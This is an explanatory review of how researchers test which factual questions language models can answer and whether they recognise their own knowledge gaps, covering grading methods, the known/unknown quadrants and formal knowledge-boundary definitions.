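# Known and Unknown Questions for Language Models: The Taxonomies and How They Are Measured

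## How factual questions are put to a model and graded

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training on very large collections of text sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and stores a great deal of factual information in them. The information a model can draw on from its weights alone, without a document or search engine, is usually called parametric knowledge. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting questions by whether a model has the answer and whether it gives any sign of having it. The schemes sometimes classify the same question differently, but most start from the same experiment, which is to ask the model a question and grade what it produces.

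### From a question to a mark

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the correct answer is Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, which makes the question harder than it looks.

The clumsy wording comes from a template. The database Wikidata stores a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, in this case (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). A template for the relation turns the subject into a question, and the object becomes the reference answer, or gold answer. Researchers can produce thousands of questions this way, but they have to choose the relations carefully. A model can guess capital cities fairly well because there are only about 200. "Where is X located?" has several right answers. *Inside-Out* kept four relations: spouse, manufacturer,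 record label and author.

Facts in ordinary prose are less regular, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as a proposition that links two entities in the order the source text mentions them. A direct question asks for the second entity, and a reverse question asks for the first, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis).

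The Volvo question is a closed-book question, since the model gets no documents and no tools. It does get a prompt, which in this case instructed Gemma to reply with the right entity and nothing else. The model then computes probabilities for the first token of its answer, the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

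P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Gemma assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW", 0.012 to "Volvo", and close to zero to the gold answer, "Volvo Buses". Each score is a product of token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so long answers tend to score below short ones. A common correction takes the *n*-th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens, which raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114.

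The method of choosing tokens also affects the answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it has to produce "BMW", because the answer's probability of 0.761 is the product of its token probabilities, so none of them can be below 0.761. Temperature sampling draws tokens at random. At temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. In 1,000 draws at temperature 1, one would expect roughly 760 answers of "BMW" and a dozen of "Volvo". When Gekhman and colleagues ran them, "Volvo Buses" never came up. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable whole answer, when a probable first token is followed by improbable ones. Across the three small models in the study, greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, against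 22.3% for the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers.

Responses can be graded by exact match or by a judge. Exact match compares the response with the gold answer as strings of characters, so it would reject "Volvo". A judge is a second language model that compares them for meaning, and the one in this study accepted "Volvo". The researchers checked the judge against 1,080 answers that they had labelled by hand. Exact match never accepted a wrong answer, but it accepted only about 19% of the correct ones for manufacturers and 40% for record labels. The judge accepted practically all of the correct answers, but also a few wrong ones. For manufacturers, about 91% of the answers it accepted were right.

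Many benchmarks now use a judge that assigns one of three grades. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, with responses graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged response can be graded incorrect even if it includes the right answer, as when it names the right footballer but adds that a second one may have scored too. When the researchers read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the judge on two. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned the set and reduced it to 1,000 questions. To find problems with the judge, they had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature. Its grades varied, for example, when a response said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour and the gold answer was 200. The revised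 judge uses an explicit acceptable range for each numeric question.

### Many trials and one verdict

A single graded answer is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact, because the answer can depend on the examples in the prompt. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S for the capital of Toledo District, which is Punta Gorda. Their version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with four similar questions and their answers. Greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, gave Punta Gorda with some sets of examples and Belmopan with others.

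Wording has the same effect, and researchers have had to deal with it since the practice of testing models for facts began with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). In that paper, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model predicted the missing word. They wrote one template per relation, found that other templates did better or worse, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. Jiang and colleagues then raised the scores of BERT, the strongest model in that first test, by querying it with a range of paraphrases, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) recounts.

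Whether a model knows an answer is therefore undefined without a rule for combining trials. That rule is part of the operationalization, the concrete test that stands in for the concept. On the Volvo question, Gemma can pass or fail with the same weights, depending on the rule. It fails under greedy decoding, and almost certainly fails if most of eight sampled answers must be correct. If one correct answer is enough, the result depends on the number of draws. At a probability of 0.012 per draw, the chance of getting "Volvo" at least once is about 9% in eight draws, 70% in a hundred, and nearly 100% in a thousand.

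Studies differ in how they sample answers and how many must be correct. The PaLM study uses ten prompts per question, takes one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt, and sorts questions into four categories by the share of correct answers. Calderon and colleagues take eight responses per question at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. They count a fact as stored in the model if the model succeeds on either of two prompts that reproduce the fact's original context, and as known if it succeeds on all four of the fact's ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse.

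Generous grading rules reward luck. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes an example suggested by Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, it can pick a number at random and be right about three times in four.

### Thinking before answering

Elicitation is everything done to get an answer from a model, including the choice of wording, examples, decoding settings and thinking time. Many current models can write intermediate text before answering, and some let users turn this on or off, so researchers can compare the same weights with and without thinking.

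*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with thinking on and off. Asked in which year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its intermediate text contained nothing useful, since the model only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. When the researchers replaced that text with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model still answered 2018, but with a single copy of the phrase its answer was wrong again. Across all of SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with real thinking. In other cases the content of the thinking did help. For example, the model found the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine.

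Even models that think by default may answer better when asked to think step by step. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added this request and saw small gains for GPT-OSS-20B, of 1.1% and 1.3% on two older sets of trivia questions. But thinking makes it harder to tell whether a model has stored an answer, since it may work out or guess one that it never stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test for storage.

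### Scoring answers the model did not give

Instead of asking the model for an answer, a researcher can supply one and measure how the model responds. For P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True". The proposed answer may be one that the model generated, which makes the task harder because models tend to rate their own mistakes as plausible.

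A probe goes further in. Between prompt and output the network computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, which are its internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read some property off those numbers, here whether an answer is correct. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained linear probes on questions that they kept apart from the test questions, so that the probe could not simply learn the tested facts itself. Here are the results for the Volvo B58, with all scores from Gemma 2 9B:

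| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

P(True) rules out the two worst candidates but cannot distinguish Volvo Buses from BMW Group. The probe ranks both correct answers highest, but its top score is below one half, so it would reject all six answers if used as a yes-or-no test. Whether ranking the answers correctly counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined.

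### Existence, possession and awareness

It is easy to confuse whether a question has an answer, whether the model has that answer, and whether the model detects that it has it.

Whether a question has an answer doesn't depend on the model being tested, and benchmark makers try to settle this beforehand. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question with a link to evidence, and a second person had to arrive at the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues still estimate that about 3% of the entries are faulty. When models don't know an answer, they often respond as if it doesn't exist or isn't documented. Haas and colleagues quote a model's response when asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. The model responded that it could find no such player and that he might have played at a level that isn't well documented online. His full name is Juan Pablo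 Guzmán Perdomo.

Whether a model possesses a fact depends on what is in its weights, but nobody can observe possession directly. Greedy answers, repeated samples, P(True) and probes are all indirect evidence, and they give conflicting results for the Volvo B58.

Whether a model is aware of what it knows has to be measured separately from whether it knows it. P(True) comes close, but as Kadavath and colleagues observe, it strictly concerns the world, since it is the probability that a given answer is correct. They therefore also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. They acknowledge that such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for everyone, so they compared two models of similar ability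 with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The quadrants of known and unknown classify questions by both knowledge and awareness, so using them requires measuring both, which is difficult.

How often a model answers "I don't know" is weak evidence of how well it recognizes what it doesn't know, because the rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the SimpleQA results of 2024, GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and got 38.2% right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 28.9% right, which might suggest that Claude knew less and was more aware of it. In the research group Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark, published on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when the questions were given without instructions. In August 2026 Epoch began to add a short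 instruction describing the exercise as "a guessing game, not a test", and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models it tested again. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found the same sensitivity in open models that had been given a scoring rule with a confidence threshold of 0.75. The models declined 24% of the questions when the rule was expressed as point penalties, 10% and 35% under two paraphrases of that version, and 55% when the prompt dropped the threshold and merely permitted them to decline.

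## The four quadrants of known and unknown

The best-known scheme that sorts things by both possession and awareness of knowledge comes from a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A journalist asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, about reports that no evidence directly linked Baghdad to terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. He replied that there are known knowns (things we know we know), known unknowns (things we know we don't know) and unknown unknowns (things we don't know we don't know). In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld gave an example of each: the fact that gravity makes objects fall, the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

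Rumsfeld had heard a variant of the terms in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both men served on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it wasn't happening. An engineer had already used "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in 1979, in evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining. In *None too solid* (1993), a paper on medical ignorance, the philosopher Ann Kerwin included both terms along with taboos, denial, error (things we think we know but don't) and tacit knowing (things we don't know we know).

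Rumsfeld's list had no place for tacit knowing. Slavoj Žižek, in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, a 2004 article, added it as a fourth term, the unknown known. Žižek, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, meant the beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, and his example was the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Papers on language models use the term without this meaning. With four terms, the scheme fits a table with two axes, in which the noun stands for possession and the adjective for awareness:

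| | The knower has the answer | The knower lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The knower is aware of this | known known | known unknown |
| The knower is unaware of this | unknown known | unknown unknown |

The table has no separate cell for Kerwin's errors. Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, calls them false convictions and puts them among the unknown unknowns, together with things a person has never thought about. In the 2013 documentary *The Unknown Known*, Rumsfeld first defined the title phrase as things you think you know but turn out not to, which are unknown unknowns in the table. He later defined it as things you know without knowing that you do.

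Smithson also insists on tracking who attributes ignorance to whom. People can't report their own current false convictions, because anyone who calls a belief false has already given it up, so someone else has to assign things to that cell. For a language model, the person who does this is usually the researcher who has the gold answer. Welsh (2019), in *What do you know?*, adds that whether something is known depends on whether a particular person knows it here and now. Replying to a reader, he gave the example of Archimedes' discoveries. They survived in the Middle East during the Dark Ages, but he wouldn't count them as known to a western European of the time.

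### How papers on language models fill the cells

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, apply the quadrants to what humanity knows. Their known known is the boiling temperature of water, and their known unknown is the number of planets in the universe. Their unknown unknown is how gravity works, "before it was discovered", so a question's quadrant also depends on the date. Their unknown known is how to tell the stomach to digest, which the body does without instruction and a closed-book question could hardly test. They later shorten "known unknowns" to "unknown questions" and "known knowns" to "known questions". This leaves one axis, whether people have a definite answer, and they consider the model's awareness only when they check its responses for expressions of uncertainty.

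Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) treat the model as the knower in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which introduced the SelfAware dataset. The horizontal axis of their "Know-Unknow Quadrant" is the model's memory capacity for knowledge, and the vertical axis is its "ability to comprehend and utilize knowledge". The ratio of known knowns to unknown knowns indicates how well a model applies the knowledge it has, and they expect step-by-step prompting to raise it. The ratio of known unknowns to unknown unknowns indicates how well the model understands its own limits, which they call self-knowledge. The vertical axis therefore measures two different things, the use of knowledge on the side of the knowns and awareness of limits on the side of the unknowns.

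The dataset itself doesn't test whether a model has the knowledge to answer a question. Its unknown questions are ones that three analysts agreed nobody can answer, and its known questions have answers on Wikipedia. Yin and colleagues presume that a model has learned those answers because Wikipedia is part of its training data, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the known questions correctly. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) calls such benchmarks model-agnostic because they use the same known and unknown questions for every model.

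Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, turned the cells into counts. On paper, their axes are what an assistant actually knows and what it believes it knows. To find out what Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, actually knew, they sampled ten responses per question at temperature 1 and labelled the question as known only if all ten were correct. They then trained the model to give a fixed sentence of refusal to the remaining questions, and tested it on 11,313 trivia questions, usually with one greedy response each. The rules for sorting the results use the abbreviations IK ("I know") and IDK ("I don't know"):

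| Label from the ten samples | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (all ten correct) | IK-IK, known known | IDK-IDK, unknown unknown | IDK-IK, unknown known |
| Unknown (nine or fewer correct) | IK-IK, known known | IDK-IDK, unknown unknown | IK-IDK, known unknown |

The "known" or "unknown" label affects a question's quadrant only when the model refuses to answer. Otherwise the quadrant depends on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess on an unknown question counts as a known known, and a slip on a question the model had got right ten times out of ten counts as an unknown unknown. The published shares imply that some questions labelled "unknown" were counted as known knowns. The original model knew 45.05% of the test questions, meaning that it answered them correctly ten times out of ten. After training on example answers and refusals, it refused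 known questions amounting to 19.24% of the test set, which leaves 25.81% that it both knew and answered. But 28.57% of the set counted as known knowns, so at least 2.76% of the set, or about 310 questions, must have been labelled "unknown" and then answered correctly. Some of these answers may not have been lucky guesses, because the "unknown" label includes questions that the original model answered correctly nine times out of ten.

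The test of awareness is even rougher, because it counts any attempt at an answer as a belief that the model knows. Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat almost never refused, so by these rules it had almost no known unknowns. When Cheng and colleagues prompted it to reply "I don't know" where appropriate, known unknowns made up 29.58% of the test set, although the model's weights had not changed.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the scheme to models that answer questions about images. They count a question as known if the model answers it correctly at least seven times out of ten, so eight correct answers are enough under their rule but not under that of Cheng and colleagues. They also define an unknown unknown as a wrong answer to an unknown question, so wrong answers to known questions fit in no quadrant.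 Prompting mattered here too, as adding examples to the prompt raised the known unknowns of the untrained LLaVA-1.5 7B from 1.8% to 12.4% of the test set, while its correct answers barely changed (45.8% and 45.5%).

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, criticises the quadrants for lacking a formal definition and then fits its own categories into them. Known knowns are knowledge that a model produces under every tested wording, and unknown knowns are knowledge that it produces under only some wordings. Known unknowns are everything the model lacks, whether or not people know it. The survey leaves unknown unknowns undefined, saying that research has hardly explored them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) instead defines known unknowns as risks and unknown unknowns as Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody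 can attach probabilities.

### Three questions and a change of knower

The table below shows how four of these schemes classify three questions: at what temperature water boils, who makes the Volvo B58 bus and how many planets are in the universe. For the two schemes that depend on a model's performance, the table assumes a model that reliably answers the first question correctly and, like Gemma 2 9B, tends to answer "BMW" to the second.

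| Question | Amayuelas and colleagues | Yin and colleagues (dataset) | Cheng and colleagues | *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling temperature of water | known known | presumed known | known known if answered correctly, unknown known if refused | known known |
| Maker of the Volvo B58 | known known | presumed known, if Wikipedia has the answer | unknown unknown if answered "BMW", known unknown if refused | unknown known if some wording works, otherwise known unknown |
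| Number of planets in the universe | known unknown | known unknown if the response expresses uncertainty, otherwise unknown unknown | known unknown if refused, unknown unknown if the model gives a number | known unknown |

The question about the bus moves furthest across the quadrants when the knower changes. With humanity as the knower, it is a known known, because Wikidata lists the answer. With Gemma as the knower, it is a model-specific unknown, a question whose answer people have but a particular model lacks. If Gemma answers "BMW", the question becomes an unknown unknown, in the quadrant opposite the known knowns.

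The number of planets is a universal unknown, a question with no settled answer at a given date. Astronomers know this, but a model that responds with a precise number gives no sign of knowing it. A model that responds "nobody knows" gets credit for a known unknown, although it may only be repeating what its training data contained about astronomy. That would be recall of a fact about humanity, which doesn't require the model to register anything about its own knowledge. The model could also rely on the style of the question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate the answerable from the unanswerable questions in both SelfAware and the dataset of Amayuelas and colleagues from their wording alone.

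Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model can recognize an odd question more easily than a gap in its own knowledge. With the "I don't know" prompt, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 91.67% of questions about artificial entities, which it could not have learned about, but only about 54% of the ordinary trivia questions that it had failed to answer correctly ten times out of ten.

### Sensitivity to wording and unnoticed gaps

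The survey's mapping has problems with both kinds of unknown. PaLM 2-S, for instance, named the capital of Toledo District correctly after some sets of examples and incorrectly after others. This is evidence that the model has the fact but recalls it unreliably. It doesn't show whether the model was aware of having the fact, because nobody asked it whether it knew the capital. It might have correctly answered yes every time, just as people can be sure they know a name that is on the tip of their tongue.

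Welsh's essay makes probably the best argument for the mapping. He imagines someone who lists the possible reasons why a car won't start and forgets an empty tank. That person knows about empty tanks in one sense, but while making the list is unaware that anything is missing. Here failed recall and lack of awareness occur together, because the request didn't mention petrol. But a factual question names its subject, so people may recognise that they know the answer even if they can't recall it.

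The mapping also has a precedent in the vertical axis of Yin and colleagues. If the axis measures how well a model uses what it has stored, a fact that the model recalls with only some prompts is an unknown known. But the survey describes the axis as awareness, and the argument doesn't work under that description.

Gemma's scores for "BMW" were high, both as an answer and on P(True), so they gave little sign that the model lacked the fact. The survey's own passage on overconfidence describes models that give assertive, incorrect responses on unfamiliar topics. Its mapping would make these cases known unknowns, though they fit the usual description of unknown unknowns much better.

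On a more charitable reading, the awareness belongs to the researcher. A researcher with the gold answers knows that Gemma lacks the name of the bus's maker and that nobody has counted the planets, so both are known unknowns to the researcher. A fact that the model would produce only under a wording nobody has tried is an unknown known, because the researcher doesn't know that the model has it. This reading is coherent, but its quadrants describe what people know about a model and can't show what the model registers about itself.

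### Testing possession and awareness separately

The quadrants are usable only if we specify whose knowledge they describe, test whether that knower has the answer, and separately test whether it is aware of having or lacking the answer. For a language model, we should specify the version, because another model or a later version may have different knowledge. The tests have to be separate because we can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered, or from an answer whether it took itself to be guessing.

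Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, gave a model each trivia question in two independent contexts, asking for the answer in one and whether the model knew it, yes or no, in the other. *AwarenessBench* (2026) also uses separate conversations, to keep the answer from influencing the self-assessment. Park and colleagues didn't present their results as quadrants, but the share of questions in each quadrant can be calculated from the rates they published. GPT 5.2, for example, replied "Yes" to 92.59% of the questions and was wrong on 12.25% of those, which makes 11.3% of all questions unknown unknowns.

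| Model | Right, "Yes" (known known) | Right, "No" (unknown known) | Wrong, "No" (known unknown) | Wrong, "Yes" (unknown unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 81.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.9% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 14.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |

All three models claimed to know the answer to more than half of the questions they got wrong, which is strong evidence against classing everything a model doesn't know as a known unknown. The second column contains unknown knowns that were not caused by rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know the answers to many questions that it answered correctly when asked directly.

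It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that Claude was much worse than GPT 5.2 at recognising what it knew. The size of each cell also depends on how readily a model says "Yes". Park and colleagues correct for this with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of "Yes" replies among questions the model answered correctly, F is the share among questions it answered incorrectly, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If the replies carry no information about correctness, H equals F and d′ is zero. For GPT 5.2, H is 95.3% and F is 76.8%, which gives a d′ of 0.94. For Claude, the shares are 84.4% and 52.5%, and d′ is 0.95. The two models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well, but Claude was more inclined to say "No". Gemini 3 Flash had the largest share of questions on which self-assessment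 matched the result, 90.7%, but the lowest d′, 0.68. High accuracy alone can produce high agreement, since a model that is right on 93% of the questions can reach 93% agreement by always saying "Yes".

This design still judges whether a model knows something from one response per question, and the model's yes-or-no reply may reflect how famous a subject is rather than what the model has stored. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models chose which of two names they recognised better. Their choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a range of models knew the names, and at about zero with their own record on names they demonstrably knew. Park and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by first teaching a model fictional facts and then training it to judge its own knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its judgements about the fictional facts also improved, although the training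 included no questions about whether it knew them.

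## Formal definitions of what a model knows

Because a model's answer can change with the wording of a question, two papers from 2024 define knowledge by how well the model answers across all wordings. Unlike the quadrants, their definitions cover only whether the model can produce the answer, not whether it is aware of what it knows.

### Every wording, some wording, no wording

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, start from a single piece of knowledge, such as the fact that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District. (They are a different team from the makers of SelfAware.) Q is the set of all wordings that ask for the fact, A is the set of accepted names for the answer, and P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer *a* after wording *q*. The researcher picks a threshold ε above one half. Every fact then belongs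 to one of three classes:

- Prompt-agnostic knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
- Unanswerable knowledge: P(a | q) < ε for every q in Q and every a in A.
- Prompt-sensitive knowledge: everything else.

Prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts both lie inside the model's knowledge boundary, so a single working wording is enough to put a fact there.

The table below applies the definitions to Toledo District. The probabilities are invented, and the example pretends that only four wordings exist.

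| Wording | Probability of "Punta Gorda" | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 0.88 | pass | pass |
| Which town is the capital of Toledo District? | 0.81 | pass | pass |
| Toledo District has its capital in | 0.74 | pass | fail |
| Name the capital of Toledo District. | 0.63 | pass | fail |
| Class of the fact | | prompt-agnostic | prompt-sensitive |

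At a threshold of 0.9, the same fact would be unanswerable, even though greedy decoding would produce "Punta Gorda" under all four wordings because each probability is above one half. Since the class depends on the chosen threshold, researchers should report the threshold along with the class.

The formula for prompt-agnostic knowledge also mistakenly requires every accepted name to pass the threshold. "USA" and "United States" can't both have a probability above one half after the same question, so taken literally, the formula excludes any fact with two such names. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues use whichever name has the highest probability. Adding up the probabilities of all accepted names would be better, because a model that gives two correct names 45% each is right nine times out of ten, yet neither name passes the threshold.

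### Three nested boundaries

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, the survey that mapped its categories onto the quadrants, separates the wordings that exist from the wordings that somebody has tried. Here Q is the set of all pairs of a question and its answer that express a fact, and Q̂ is the part of Q that researchers have tested. The survey draws three boundaries, each inside the next:

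- The outward boundary encloses the facts for which the model answers correctly on every tested pair.
- The parametric boundary encloses the facts that the model has in its weights, which at least one pair in Q could verify, whether or not anyone has tried it.
- The universal boundary encloses everything that people know.

These boundaries separate four classes. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

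- Prompt-agnostic known: ∀(q, a) in Q̂, P(a | q) > ε
- Prompt-sensitive known: ∃(q, a) in Q with P(a | q) > ε, and ∃(q, a) in Q̂ with P(a | q) < ε
- Model-specific unknown: ∀(q, a) in Q, P(a | q) < ε
- Model-agnostic unknown, or universal unknown: Q = ∅, the empty set

In the Toledo District example, with ε at 0.8, a researcher who tries only the first two wordings will call the fact prompt-agnostic, while one who tries only the last two will see only failures. The formula classifies the fact as prompt-sensitive because the first wording would have worked, but the second researcher cannot distinguish it from a model-specific unknown. Testing more wordings can remove facts from the outward boundary, but it can only add to the list of facts that researchers have located inside the parametric boundary.

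### Searching for a wording that works

Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues have a program search for the best one. It starts from an ordinary wording and turns each token into a vector, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It then adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce the sum

Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁R(X, Q) + λ₂δ(X)

X is the current prompt. L is small when the model is likely to produce the correct answer somewhere in its output, so the model can reason before it answers. R is the distance between the model's internal representations of X and the original question, δ is the distance between the vectors in X and the vectors of real tokens, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Whenever a vector comes close enough to a real token, the program replaces it with that token, so that the result is text again.

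The term R keeps the question's meaning fixed. Without it, any string of tokens that produces an answer would count as a wording of the question, and a model would "know" a great many falsehoods, because such strings are easy to find even for wrong answers. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. With three models of that time, including Llama 7B, the program succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next. It also succeeded at least 85% of the time across the 75 tokens that the model had rated most likely, at most one of which was correct. With four tokens or fewer, it could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the top prediction.

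For this reason Yin and colleagues tested their search on false statements as well as true ones. The true facts came from ParaRel, a collection of Wikidata facts with hand-written paraphrases. The false ones came from CounterFact and included the statement that Adobe created IBM Connections. For comparison they ran AutoPrompt, an older search method that places no constraint on meaning, on the false statements. These are the shares of statements that each method drew out of LLaMA2 7B in 2024:

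| Method | True facts | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 34.4% | 1.3% |
| Any of the paraphrases | 54.8% | 3.3% |
| Constrained search | 71.4% | 3.4% |
| AutoPrompt | – | 88.4% |

The constraint mostly works, but some prompts still change the meaning of the question. Three students compared a sample of the prompts with the original questions and judged that 83.3% of the LLaMA2 prompts had kept the meaning.

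A prompt can also keep the question's meaning but hint at the answer. The search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", whose answer is indigo, to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". The new prompt reveals that the answer is a natural dye, so a model that had never learned anything about the plant might well guess indigo. Yin and colleagues present the change as a success because it gives the model room to reason. Their test with false statements is unlikely to catch such hints, since a true hint leads the model towards the true answer and away from a false one. The 71.4% may therefore include facts that LLaMA2 hadn't learned.

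Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found a related problem in prompts that a program had optimised for a whole relation, such as "manufacturer", using several hundred example facts. They repeated the optimisation on a network with random weights, which can't contain any facts, and it still gave some correct answers because the prompts had picked up regularities from the examples. Even a simple classifier that used only the words in a product's name got 62.0% of the manufacturers right, since Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey, still considered it unclear whether optimised prompts did better because they added new knowledge to the model.

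One possible repair is the control with random weights, which shows what a search has learned from its examples. It would not detect the hint about the dye, because that hint helps only a model that has already learned about indigo. To detect such hints, a researcher could put the name of an invented plant into the same prompt. If the model still answers "indigo", the prompt supplied the answer. Researchers could also limit what the prompt may add. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorised only if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model reproduce it exactly. That rule can't be applied directly here, because "indigo" is shorter than any question about it, but a similar limit could apply to the words that a search adds to an ordinary wording of the question.

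### What a finite test can settle

A fact may still be inside the boundary when a leak-free search fails to elicit it, because an untried wording might work. Gwern (2020), an essayist who experimented with GPT-3 soon after its release, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, he usually found a prompt and settings that worked eventually. Failures still can't prove absence, but a success is weaker evidence of knowledge if the prompt may have leaked the answer.

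The claim that every wording works has the opposite problem, because one failure refutes it but no number of successes can confirm it. Under the definitions of Yin and colleagues, a finite test can therefore establish only that a fact is prompt-sensitive, which takes one success and one failure. The other two labels are always provisional. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* avoids this problem for prompt-agnostic knowledge by considering only the wordings tested, but a fact may then count as prompt-agnostic only because the researcher tested very few.

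A natural fix is to measure the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly, rather than require success on "some" or "every" wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. To estimate it, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions, kept the versions that other models judged equivalent, and calculated the share that each model answered correctly. Human checks of 1,072 pairs of wordings agreed with the judges 97% to 98% of the time. A question is "reliable" if the model succeeds on every tested wording, "absent" if it fails on every one, and "brittle" otherwise. Testing more wordings can turn reliable or absent questions into brittle ones but not the reverse, so the measured share of brittle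 questions is a minimum.

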